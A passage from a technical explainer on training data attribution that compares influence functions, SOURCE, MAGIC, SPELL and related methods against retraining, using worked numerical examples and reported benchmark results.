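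The developer with the wrong cutoff date can avoid part of the problem by restricting the analysis to post-training data, because the pre-trained model is then the starting point. But post-training often has several stages, and a more accurate Hessian at the end of training doesn't recover the order of those stages. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) presents *SOURCE*, a method that uses information from the training run to handle data from different stages.

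### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues argue that the first three gaps are not errors, because the damped influence formula approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than retraining. The PBRF describes how the finished model would change if it had to do worse on one training example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were.

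Let θˢ be the finished parameters, ŷⱼ(θ) the model's output on example *j*, and ℓⱼ the loss as a function of that output. The PBRF gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/*n*) Σⱼ Dⱼ(ŷⱼ(θ), ŷⱼ(θˢ)) − ε ℓᵢ(ŷᵢ(θ)) + (λ/2)|θ − θˢ|².

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data, the second rewards a higher loss on example *i*, and the third is the damping penalty. Setting ε to 1/*n* corresponds to removing the example. Dⱼ is the Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss and its tangent at the old prediction:

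Dⱼ(*u*, *v*) = ℓⱼ(*u*) − ℓⱼ(*v*) − ℓⱼ′(*v*)(*u* − *v*).

If the loss is half the squared error, this simplifies to ½(*u* − *v*)², where the model's old prediction *v* replaces the label. The finished parameters are therefore an exact minimum at ε = 0, even if training stopped early.

To compare the PBRF with retraining, Bae and colleagues trained networks on 6,000 MNIST images and removed 20 random images, one at a time. These are the Spearman correlations between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under each definition:

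| Network | Full retraining | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations in the first column are near zero, whereas influence functions with a good solver often reached an LDS of about 0.5 in earlier sections. A single influence score is therefore a poor prediction of what one deletion would do to one model. Influence functions could still be useful for predicting the effect of larger removals, because instability in retraining can easily swamp the effect of removing one image out of 6,000.

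The last column also needs careful reading because, as Wei and colleagues point out, the PBRF's objective was designed to be close to influence functions. Agreement with the PBRF is evidence that the approximation works as intended, but it is little evidence that the PBRF is what a developer needs. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. It could also help the developer find documents that the finished model connects with the wrong cutoff date. To decide whether to delete those documents and retrain, the developer still needs the leave-one-out effect, or the effect of removing the whole group.

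### Further training from the final model

Wei and colleagues propose a more conventional target for people who have only the final model and its training data, as with many models that developers publish for download. They continue training once with the full dataset and once without example *i*. The score is the average difference over random data orders ξ:

*aᵢ* = E[*q*(θˢ + Δ₋ᵢ(ξ)) − *q*(θˢ + Δ(ξ))].

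Here *q* is the query's loss, Δ₋ᵢ is the change in parameters from further training without the example, and Δ is the change from further training with it. Subtracting the second term removes the effect of further training alone, such as the −0.22 in the four-point example.

They compared this target with eight gradient-based methods on four tabular datasets, an image classifier and a BERT language model fine-tuned to classify sentence sentiment. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training examples in turn and averaged the results over 100 data orders. The gradient dot product was among the closest matches at first, but its accuracy declined with further training. Influence functions computed with conjugate gradient or LiSSA held steady or improved, but never became as accurate as the dot product at its peak.

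A quadratic loss shows why the dot product fades. Suppose example *i*'s absence pushes the parameters along a direction with curvature *h*. After *t* steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, they have moved by the example's gradient in that direction times (1 − (1 − η*h*)ᵗ)/*h*, ignoring the example's own contribution to the curvature. With η = 0.1, the multiplier is:

| Further steps | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 |
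|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| No limit | 1 | 100 |

After one step, both directions count equally, as in a dot product. With no limit on the number of steps, the multiplier is 1/*h*, as in an influence function. After 100 steps, the multiplier is in between, and damping of 1/(η*t*) = 0.1 gives almost the same values, 0.9 and 9.1. Choosing the damping therefore also means choosing how much further training to imitate. Wei and colleagues suggest using damping to interpolate between the two kinds of method.

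None of the methods matched further training well on the image classifier or the sentiment model, where similarities were much lower than on the tabular data. Further training also takes a lot of compute because each left-out example needs its own runs, although 10 or 20 data orders gave most of the benefit of 100. It also has the warm-start gap, since further training without B changes nothing in the two-example regression above.

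### Influence over many training runs

Influence functions can also be useful when the loss has no unique minimum, if the target is a distribution of trained models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues track the response *r*, the rate at which the parameters change as example *i* loses weight. Each training step multiplies *r* by I − η*H*, where *H* is the curvature of the batch's loss, and adds a multiple of *gᵢ* if the batch contains the example. If the curvature and the gradient stay roughly constant late in training, the two effects balance when *Hr* is proportional to *gᵢ*, so *r* approaches the influence function's *H*⁻¹*gᵢ* up to a constant factor.

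Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a connection between influence functions and retraining for long training runs, without assuming a convex loss. Training with different seeds may end at different minima, and each finished model has its own influence estimate. To predict the effect of removing an example, they would train several models on the full data, shift each by its estimate, and compare the outputs before and after. This takes several training runs, but the same models can be reused for any example.

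The distributions of a model's predictions across training runs, with and without an example, can be compared by their means, their variances or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. In a small regression, removing one example shifted the mean prediction most, but removing a different example changed the distribution most and made the runs disagree much more. On a dataset of concrete strengths, the shifts were estimated by differentiating through training instead. The estimated outputs after removing a subset of the data were closer to the retrained models' outputs than the outputs from before the removal were.

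The theory justifies using influence functions on neural networks better than the original derivation does, but only when training is long. It gives less support for using them on a language model trained on most documents only once. It also describes the distribution of models that training could produce, so it doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for the one model a developer has released.

### Removing groups

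Influence functions predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up their individual scores. Suppose we fit a one-parameter model to the targets 3, 3 and 0. With squared error, the best fit is their average, 2. Removing one of the 3s lowers it to 1.5, and removing both lowers it to 0. The influence estimate for each 3 is a shift of −1/3, so the estimate for both is −2/3, a third of the true shift of −2.

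As in the four-point example, the formula keeps the curvature fixed, as if all three targets were still holding the parameter in place. In fact, removing one copy makes the fit more sensitive to the removal of the other. A Newton step accounts for this by using only the curvature of the remaining data, *H*₋ₜ, for a removed group *T*:

shift = *H*₋ₜ⁻¹ Σᵢ *gᵢ*, with the sum over the examples in *T*.

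In the example, the gradients add up to −2 and the remaining curvature is 1, so the step gives the correct shift of −2. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that 2019 experiments by Koh and colleagues on logistic regression supported the accuracy of this approach for groups. But every group needs a new matrix inverse, and a group's estimated effect is no longer the sum of its examples' effects, so it's hard to search for the most influential group.

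Rubinstein and Hopkins compromise by taking a Newton step for each example separately and adding the results:

shift = Σᵢ (*H* − *Hᵢ*)⁻¹ *gᵢ*.

*Hᵢ* is example *i*'s own contribution to the curvature. In linear regression, accounting for it gives the leverage correction from the four-point example, which divides the ordinary estimate by 1 − *hᵢ*. Logistic regression uses the same correction, with *hᵢ* = *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) *xᵢ*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*xᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the predicted probability. The correction needs one extra product with the inverse Hessian per training example, and Rubinstein and Hopkins report that it added negligible running time in their experiments.

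One study tested rescaled influence functions on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, using logistic regression on fixed features. The tasks had 1,600 to 9,600 training examples and 512 to 3,294 features. The study removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, either at random or in clusters of similar examples. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effects of removal, while the rescaled versions came close to the results of retraining in nearly every case. The two methods agreed when there were many more examples than features, or when regularization was strong.

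These results are convincing for logistic regression, but they don't cover the training of deep networks. In the two-example regression with several minima, B's gradient is zero and its leverage is 1, so the leverage correction divides zero by zero. The correction also has little effect on compressed gradients, because with 1.7 million documents and 4,096 numbers per gradient, the average leverage is at most 0.0024. This may be why *TRAK* found that its leverage term made little difference.

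The correction can't capture interactions between duplicates either. In the example with three targets, it changes the estimate for removing both 3s from −0.67 to −1, which is half the true shift. If there are 50 targets of 2 and 50 of 0, removing all the 2s shifts the parameter from 1 to 0. Influence functions predict a shift of −0.5, and rescaling changes this only to −0.505 because each example's leverage is 0.01. Rubinstein and Hopkins's error bound assumes that different examples overlap little, and it grows with the square of the number of examples removed.

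Bae and colleagues saw the same problem in a neural network, where linearization error and the warm-start gap both rose sharply as they removed more of the training data. If 20 documents state the same wrong cutoff date, the developer should therefore test removing all 20 directly.

### Tests on language models

The evidence from language models is mixed, even among studies that compare scores with leave-one-out effects. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two such studies on fine-tuned models. Quirke and colleagues (2026) found that K-FAC matched leave-one-out effects better than TrackStar did, while Jaburi and colleagues (2025) found that plain gradient similarity often did as well as EK-FAC.

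When Sindlinger and colleagues searched pre-training data for grammatical patterns and facts, they mainly ranked sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on a wrong one, such as "The boy hurt herself". Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough for reflexives or for words such as "anymore". The loss on a whole sentence depends on much besides the pattern of interest, so a poorly chosen query can be mistaken for a failure of the method. The developer could use the difference between the log-probabilities of the wrong and right cutoff dates as the query.

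Even with a contrast, influence functions weren't always the best choice. BM25 found sentences with the right reflexives every time, far more often than any influence method. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. In addition, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these on scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text too much weight.

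Sentences with only one of the names may still have influenced the answer, and the retraining results give this some support. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a second Wikipedia model without the sentences that mention both names in a fact the first model had learned. They also removed sentences with only one of the names if that name was not too common. The first model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts they tested, and the second still got about 400 of those right. It may have got some of these right by lucky elimination, since the benchmark is multiple choice and removing a name also removes it as a competing answer. Even so, deleting every document that states a fact may not stop a model from getting it right.

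## Differentiating through the training run

Differentiating through the training run accounts for the order of the data, which influence functions ignore. It traces the effect of each training example from the step that used it, through every later step, to the final parameters. The method works even if training hasn't reached a minimum, but the developer needs records of the run.

### How a change passes from step to step

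Suppose training uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η, and something shifts the parameters by a small vector *d* just before step *t*. The gradient at the shifted parameters differs from the original gradient by about Hₜ*d*, where Hₜ is the Hessian of that step's batch loss. The step subtracts η times this difference, so the shift afterwards is

*d* − ηHₜ*d* = (I − ηHₜ)*d*.

Removing example *i* from step *s* shifts the parameters by η*gᵢ*, and each later step multiplies that shift by its own factor. In a run of *k* steps, the query's loss therefore changes by about

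η *g_q*ᵀ (I − ηHₖ)(I − ηHₖ₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηHₛ₊₁) *gᵢ*.

Here *gᵢ* is the example's gradient at step *s*, and *g_q* is the query's gradient at the end of training. If training used the example several times, its score is the sum of one such term per use.

Without the factors in the middle, this would be a dot product of two gradients, much like the terms TracIn adds up. The factors shrink shifts in steep directions and preserve them in flat ones, and they can also make a shift in one parameter produce a shift in another. If η is 0.1 and the Hessian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), one step changes a shift of (1, 0) into (0.8, −0.1). An example with the gradient (1, 0) can therefore affect a query with the gradient (0, 1), even though the gradients' dot product is zero.

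Multiplying a vector by one factor at a time avoids computing the product of matrices itself. A backward pass starts from *g_q* and runs from the last training step to the first, with one Hessian-vector product per step. At each step, the dot products of the current vector with the gradients in the batch give the scores for that step. One backward pass therefore scores every training example for one query. Working forwards from *gᵢ* instead gives one example's effect on every query.

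A run with one parameter and two steps is small enough to work through by hand. The parameter starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the loss is half the squared error. Step 1 uses example A, with target 4, and moves the parameter to 2. Step 2 uses example B, with target 0, and moves it back to 1. The query has target 3, so its final loss is 2 and its gradient is −2. The backward pass goes like this:

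1. Raising B's weight changes the final parameter at a rate of −1. Multiplying by −2 gives B a derivative of 2.
2. Step 2 halves any earlier shift, because 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The query's sensitivity to the parameter before that step is therefore −2 × 0.5 = −1.
3. Raising A's weight changes the parameter after step 1 at a rate of 2. Multiplying by −1 gives A a derivative of −2.

Removing an example lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted changes in loss are +2 for A and −2 for B. The actual changes are +2.5 and −1.5. TracIn's term for A would be 6, because it uses the query's larger gradient at the start of step 1 and leaves out the halving in step 2.

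### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

The backward pass needs the parameters at every step. For a model with seven billion parameters, saving them over 10,000 steps would take 140 terabytes. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that avoids this by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the average gradients, curvature and learning rate as constant within each one.

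In a segment of *K* steps, a direction with curvature *h* then has the same factor, 1 − η*h*, at every step. Multiplying *K* of these together gives about e^(−η*Kh*), which is the share of an earlier shift that survives the segment. Averaged over the steps at which an example might appear, its own effect by the end of the segment is proportional to its gradient times

(1 − e^(−η*Kh*)) / *h*.

SOURCE computes this effect for the segment that used the example, multiplies it by the surviving share for each later segment, and takes the dot product with the query's gradient. If several segments used the example, it adds up the results.

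For example, suppose post-training has two stages of 1,000 steps each, with a learning rate of 0.01 and the same curvature in both. The table shows how much each method multiplies a document's gradient in a steep direction and a flat one:

| Curvature | SOURCE, document in stage 1 | SOURCE, document in stage 2 | Damped influence function, either stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
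| 0.01 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

In the steep direction, the second stage erases almost everything the model learned from a document in the first. The influence function here uses damping of 1/(η*K*) = 0.1. Bae and colleagues show that this choice makes it almost the same as SOURCE with a single segment.

The developer with the wrong cutoff date could give each post-training stage its own segment and need only a handful of checkpoints. If the gradients or curvature change quickly within a stage, splitting it further makes the approximation more accurate but takes more computation. SOURCE also treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent, although each step starts where the last one ended. The practical version estimates curvature with EK-FAC, so it also has EK-FAC's errors.

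SOURCE averages over possible batch orders, so it predicts the average model. Bae and colleagues report that it predicted retraining better than earlier methods in regression, image classification and text classification. Its advantage was clearest for models that had stopped training early or had trained in stages, the two situations it was designed for. It may still take a lot of computation. *MathaMAGICal* reports that SOURCE hit a 24-hour limit on its small language models while still processing the curvature of the first segment.

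### MAGIC and the replay algorithm

MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom introduced, doesn't approximate the curvature or average over steps. It computes the exact metagradient, which is the derivative of the query with respect to every example's weight, taken back through the whole training run. The algorithm that does this is REPLAY, and one backward pass with it is a replay:

1. Train the model with a fixed seed and data order, and save its state at some of the steps. The state includes the parameters and any running averages the optimizer keeps.
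2. At the end, compute how the query responds to a small change in the final state.
3. Restore the state and batch for the last step. Compute how the query responds, through this step, to the weight of each example in the batch.
4. Convert the query's sensitivity to the state after the step into its sensitivity to the state before it. For plain gradient descent, this means multiplying by I − ηH.
5. Repeat the previous two stages for each earlier step, then add up the contributions for each example.

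REPLAY saves storage by recomputing most of the states. For a run of 1,000 steps, one could save every hundredth state, then rerun the final 100 steps from the state saved at step 900 to recover the states in between. After differentiating backward through those steps, one would discard their states and do the same for the previous 100 steps. This stores at most about 110 states and repeats the training once. REPLAY applies the same idea at several levels, so its storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

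Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in the single-model setting, where retraining repeats the same seed and data order. They removed random subsets of 1% of the training data. For ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC. For Gemma-2B, a language model, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true losses in absolute terms, so they needed no rescaling.

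The single-model test favours MAGIC because TRAK and EK-FAC predict the average response over seeds. But the other methods' disadvantage can't explain why MAGIC's own scores are close to the maximum of 1. The tests covered 50 test images for ResNet-9 and 32 multiple-choice questions for Gemma-2B. For Gemma-2B, Ilyas and Engstrom differentiated through fine-tuning on about 300,000 examples with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The result therefore doesn't show that MAGIC works for pre-training or for training all of a large model's parameters.

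Each replay answers one query, and Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC to answer a single query. Their computation stays roughly constant as the number of queries grows, while MAGIC's grows in proportion, so MAGIC loses its advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. The developer with the wrong cutoff date has only one query, so MAGIC would take as much computation as repeating post-training three to five times. That is far less than repeating it 1.7 million times, but several times as much as computing every document's gradient in one pass.

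### Smooth training

A derivative is useful only if training responds smoothly to the training examples' weights. Doubling a small change in one example's weight should roughly double the change in the model's output on the query. In many ordinary training setups, the derivative instead changes wildly between one weight and a slightly different one. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that no additive attribution method can predict the results of retraining well in such cases.

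The problem can arise with Adam, which divides by √*v*, where *v* is a running average of squared gradients. The derivative of √*v* is 1/(2√*v*). For a parameter whose gradients have been tiny, *v* might be 10⁻¹², which makes this derivative 500,000. Adding a constant of 10⁻⁶ inside the square root, as Ilyas and Engstrom did for Gemma-2B, limits the derivative to 500.

Finding a smooth version of a training setup can take work. It is simpler to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the attribution from there, but this leaves out the effects of the data used in those steps. Fine-tuning has an advantage because it starts from a trained model.

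If an existing model's training wasn't smooth, the developer can train a new version smoothly and attribute that model's behaviour instead. But the new model may not give the same wrong cutoff date, and even if it does, it may have learned the date from different documents.

### An exact derivative is still a linear prediction

MAGIC predicts the effect of removing an example by assuming that the derivative at full weight stays constant as the weight falls to zero. For a group, it adds the predictions for its members. In the two-step run above, the predictions for A and B sum to zero, but removing both leaves the parameter at 0 and raises the query's loss by 2.5.

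The two-example regression from the discussion of several minima shows a more serious failure. Example A has the input (1, 1), B has the input (1, 0), both have target 2, and the parameters start at (0, 0). The query is the model's prediction for B's input. With a learning rate of 0.1 and both examples in every step, the results are:

| Steps | Prediction with B | Prediction without B | True change | Change predicted from the exact derivative |
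|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.56 | 0.89 | −0.66 | −0.40 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.04 |

After enough training, any positive weight on B brings the parameters to (2, 0). Halving B's weight then changes almost nothing, and only removing it completely makes a difference. The derivative is correct in both rows, but in the second it poorly predicts the effect of deleting B. Following the training path therefore doesn't by itself solve the problem of several minima.

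This is also why MAGIC's accuracy falls as removals grow. Its LDS was nearly perfect when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data, but clearly lower at 20%. They describe MAGIC as optimal in some sense among linear predictors, which is reasonable for small random removals. More computation would not improve its predictions for large removals, because the derivative is already exact.

### Many queries with fewer replays

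A developer with 500 queries would need 500 replays, or the equivalent of 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* presents two methods, MAGE and SPELL, that estimate all the scores from fewer replays.

Both methods rely on being able to start a replay from any weighted sum of query gradients. The replay then returns the same weighted sum of the queries' scores for each training example. If Y is the matrix with one row of scores per query and *z* is the vector of weights, one replay returns *z*ᵀY. The two methods differ in how they choose *z*.

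After each replay, the method approximates every query's row as a combination of the measurements so far. This requires each row's overlap with the new measurement, which the method computes by following that measurement forwards through training. One such forward pass covers all the queries. Each round therefore takes a replay and a forward pass, so counting replays alone understates the computation.

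MAGE chooses combinations that capture as much as possible of the query gradients' total squared length. This is suitable when the estimated matrix should be close to Y overall. SPELL is designed to give every query equal importance. It begins like MAGE, uses the first measurements to estimate the length of each row, and then gives more weight to queries with short rows.

The researchers tested both methods on ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They averaged results over ten training runs for CIFAR-10 and four for TinyStories. The table gives results for 500 queries. The reconstruction error is the size of the error in the estimated matrix divided by the size of Y, and the LDS is measured by removing 1% of the training data.

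| Method | Replays | CIFAR-10 reconstruction error | CIFAR-10 LDS | TinyStories reconstruction error | TinyStories LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 queries | 50 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.995 |

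MAGE reconstructs the scores much better than SPELL but predicts retraining worse. For example, suppose there are three queries and a budget of one replay. The first query's row has length 100. The other two rows have length 1, are identical to each other and have nothing in common with the first. MAGE measures the first row, which leaves a reconstruction error of 0.014. This gives no information about the other two queries, so its average LDS is at most 1/3. A method that treats all rows as equally long would instead use the replay to measure the two identical rows. Its reconstruction error would be almost 1, but its average LDS could reach 2/3.

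Row lengths are just as uneven in the real matrices. On CIFAR-10, the longest and shortest of 1,000 rows differed in length by more than eight orders of magnitude, and the longest quarter accounted for 99.2% of the total squared length. With 500 replays, MAGE's LDS was 0.92 for that quarter and 0.35 for the shortest. SPELL's ranged from 0.59 to 0.76. The exact scores reached an LDS of 0.88 even for the shortest rows, so these queries are predictable, and MAGE did poorly on them because its measurements were used on longer rows.

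A developer can check for this imbalance before running any replays by comparing the lengths of the query gradients, which ranked the rows by length almost perfectly. The imbalance probably arises because the model already fits some queries very well, which makes their gradients tiny. An estimate of the total effect on the loss that uses little compute could reasonably ignore these queries, but a developer who wants an explanation for each query could not.

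SPELL's scores are far below MAGIC's, and a better choice of combinations would close little of the gap. Even when the 50 combinations were chosen using the full matrix, which no one would have in practice, the LDS was only 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 on TinyStories. Fifty combinations cannot represent 500 queries accurately if the queries depend on the training data in different ways. A developer who cares most about a few of the queries would do better to replay those individually.

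The comparison also leaves out influence functions. Going by Ilyas and Engstrom's timings, TRAK or EK-FAC takes about as much computation as 20 to 100 replays, however many queries there are. The two methods' LDS of 0.25 came from a different ResNet-9 experiment, so it isn't directly comparable with SPELL's 0.34 for 50 replays, but SPELL's advantage with equal computation may be modest.

### Matching the optimizer

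Deng and colleagues used approximations that take less computation than MAGIC to study why methods that follow the training path make errors. One source of error is a mismatch between the formula and the training setup, such as assuming plain gradient descent for a model trained with AdamW. Another is the straight-line approximation at each step. Rounding errors and hardware inconsistencies also contribute, but they affect retraining too, and Deng and colleagues found them relatively small.

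The optimizer mismatch matters because removing an example changes AdamW's two running averages as well as the parameters, and the changed averages affect later steps. AdamW-influence, the corrected method, tracks the changes in the parameters and both averages together. It needs about three times the memory and computation of SGD-influence, the version for plain gradient descent.

For larger models, AdamW-influence shortens gradients by keeping a random selection of the parameters instead of using a random projection, which would mix parameters that AdamW scales separately. For language models, it averages over several selections. It also estimates curvature from individual gradients, so unlike MAGIC it doesn't compute an exact derivative.

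The table shows rank correlations between the estimated and true effects of removing an example from one step and repeating the rest of the run. For each model, it gives results at the highest and lowest learning rates in the main comparison. All the models were trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
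| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

AdamW-influence did better than SGD-influence in every case. When Deng and colleagues trained both digit networks with plain gradient descent instead, SGD-influence did better, so the benefit comes from matching the optimizer. Their samples were small. They measured the true effects of 200 training examples for each digit network and 50 for each language model, and they fine-tuned Llama on 512 examples.

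Higher learning rates made both methods less accurate, because a larger step takes the parameters further from the point where the straight-line approximation holds. These errors accumulate over longer runs. For GPT-2 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, doubling the training data from 512 to 1,024 passages lengthened the run from 48 steps to 96, and AdamW-influence's correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33. At 10⁻⁵, it fell only from 0.81 to 0.79.

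The good results at low learning rates are less impressive than they look, because predicting the effect of one example is easy when the model barely changes. Adam usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so 78 steps at 10⁻⁵ move each parameter of the digit networks by roughly 0.001 at most. A developer can't lower the learning rate this far to get better attribution, because the model would learn too little.

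Deng and colleagues also derive a way to estimate, without retraining, which scores have the largest errors. It needs one extra Hessian-vector product per step. On the digit networks, its ranking of training examples had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the ranking by true error, but they did not test it on the language models.

### Long runs and short windows

MAGIC avoids the optimizer mismatch because it differentiates the update that training actually used. It still relies on a linear prediction over the whole run, and *MathaMAGICal* examines how this can play out when the run is long. The paper trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and chains such as multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying, which the 200 test problems required.

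The smaller model trained for 30,518 steps. As MAGIC went back through them, the query's sensitivity to the model's state grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.4% per step, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the whole run, but the usual 32-bit format can only hold numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores overflowed.

Limiting the size of the sensitivity at each step removed the overflow, but the resulting scores had an LDS of only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each value comes from 12 retrained subsets, too few to distinguish the scores from chance or to rule out moderate accuracy. The limit also makes the scores inexact as derivatives. A number format with a larger range might not have helped either, because if training amplifies small changes this strongly, the derivative describes only changes in an example's weight that are much smaller than deleting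 it.

MAGIC gave much better results over short stretches. The researchers took four checkpoints from the larger model's run, trained each for another 100 steps on new data, and attributed only those steps. They then removed random subsets of 1% of the new data and retrained from the same checkpoint, using 48 subsets and eight queries per window:

| Test problems solved at the checkpoint | Median LDS |
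|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

All four windows come from one training run, so they show that the method can work at different stages of learning, but not how often it would work in other runs. Dot products of gradients at the starting checkpoint had an LDS of 0.21 and 0.13 in the two windows where the researchers tried them. On the smaller model, their LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 in four windows.

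Longer windows were less reliable. On the smaller model, with 256 blocks of text per step, MAGIC's LDS ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, but fell to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Batch size also mattered, and the researchers often changed it together with the number of steps, so they don't single out either as the main cause. MAGIC worked over full runs of 2,000 steps for ResNet-9 and 256 steps for the TinyStories model, so there is no universal limit of a few hundred steps. With batches of 256, one pass through 1.7 million post-training documents would take about 6,600 steps, longer than any of these successful runs but shorter than the one that failed.

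Even accurate scores may apply only to the run they came from. The researchers attributed the same blocks of text in windows that differed in batch size, optimizer or Adam's smoothing constant, and the rankings correlated at only −0.01 to 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better, at 0.00 to 0.08. MAGIC predicts how one specific model would respond, so these results don't show that it failed. But a developer who deletes the top-ranked documents and retrains with a new seed could find that those documents no longer matter.

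Patterns across types of data were more stable. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, single facts, descriptions in words, and code. While the model was learning the skill, worked examples and single facts appeared at two to three times their normal rate among the most helpful 5% of blocks. They were almost equally common among the most harmful 5%, so the scores show that the model was sensitive to these formats, not that every block in them helped.

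To measure the overall benefit of each family, the researchers removed it and trained for eight passes through the remaining data, with three seeds per family. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after the same amount of random data was removed. The average fell to 126 without single facts, 139 without code and 144 without descriptions in words. The families rank in the same order by their share of the most helpful blocks, although four items would match by chance one time in 24. Worked examples also use the same format as the test, which probably explains part of their effect.

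## Choosing a method for a given budget and checking it

The choice of method depends on what the developer will do with the answer and on what remains of the training run. It is easiest to settle six points in this order:

1. Supporting text or a cause. A text search is enough to show where a statement appears in the training data. Deciding whether to delete data requires an estimate of what retraining would do.
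2. One model or the average. MAGIC estimates how one particular run would have changed. If the developer will retrain with a new seed anyway, the average over seeds matters more, and SOURCE, TRAK or influence functions suit it better.
3. The number of queries. Each replay answers one query, while stored gradients can answer thousands. Many queries can also become one. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, let the query be any function of the trained model, such as its average loss on a test set. A developer who wants to know which data made a model worse on 500 prompts overall needs one replay, not 500.
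4. The size of the dataset. Computing every gradient is practical for a few million documents. For billions of documents, it can take a large fraction of the computation used for training.
5. Single examples or groups. If the decision is whether to drop a whole source, such as one publisher's articles, scores for sources are more useful than scores for articles.
6. Checkpoints and logs. With only the final parameters and the training data, the developer can use gradient similarity or influence functions. SOURCE also needs checkpoints from each stage. A replay needs the data order and training that repeats exactly, because it rebuilds most of the run.

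In the table, a "pass" means computing the gradient of every training example once.

| Method | Preparation | Each query | Storage | Required access | Best-supported use | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Indexing, no gradients | Seconds | Text index | Training text | Finding exact wording or statements of a fact | Misses causes that don't resemble the query |
| Embedding search | One forward pass per example | Seconds | A few hundred numbers per example | Training text | Short lists of similar examples | Ignores the model's errors and the training run |
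| TracIn | None | One pass per checkpoint, shared by a batch of queries | Checkpoints | Data, checkpoints | Finding mislabelled data | Ignores curvature and later training |
| EK-FAC influence functions | Two passes through a sample | One pass, shared by dozens of queries | Curvature factors | Data, final parameters | A few queries on a fine-tuned model | Ignores training order, predicts single deletions poorly |
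| LoGra, LoRIF | One pass | Seconds to minutes | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes per example | Data, final parameters | Many queries on a large dataset | Compression hides weak effects |
| TRAK | Several training runs, one pass for each model | Short search | Thousands of numbers per example and model | Data, training recipe | Average-model effects in small classifiers | Heavy projection mixes strong and weak examples |
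| SOURCE | Curvature for each segment | One pass per segment | A few checkpoints and curvature factors | Data, checkpoints from each stage | Training in stages or stopped early | Long computation, EK-FAC's errors |
| MAGIC | One recorded run | 3–5 training runs | Some saved training states | Data order, optimizer state, smooth training | A few queries about one model | Long unstable runs, large removals |
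| SPELL | A chosen number of replays and forward passes | Almost nothing further | As for MAGIC, plus the measurements | As for MAGIC | Hundreds of queries about one model | Much less accurate than separate replays |
| Datamodels | Up to hundreds of thousands of runs | One regression | Outputs of every model | Data, training recipe | Small models | Too many runs for a large model |

### Four shortcuts and their errors

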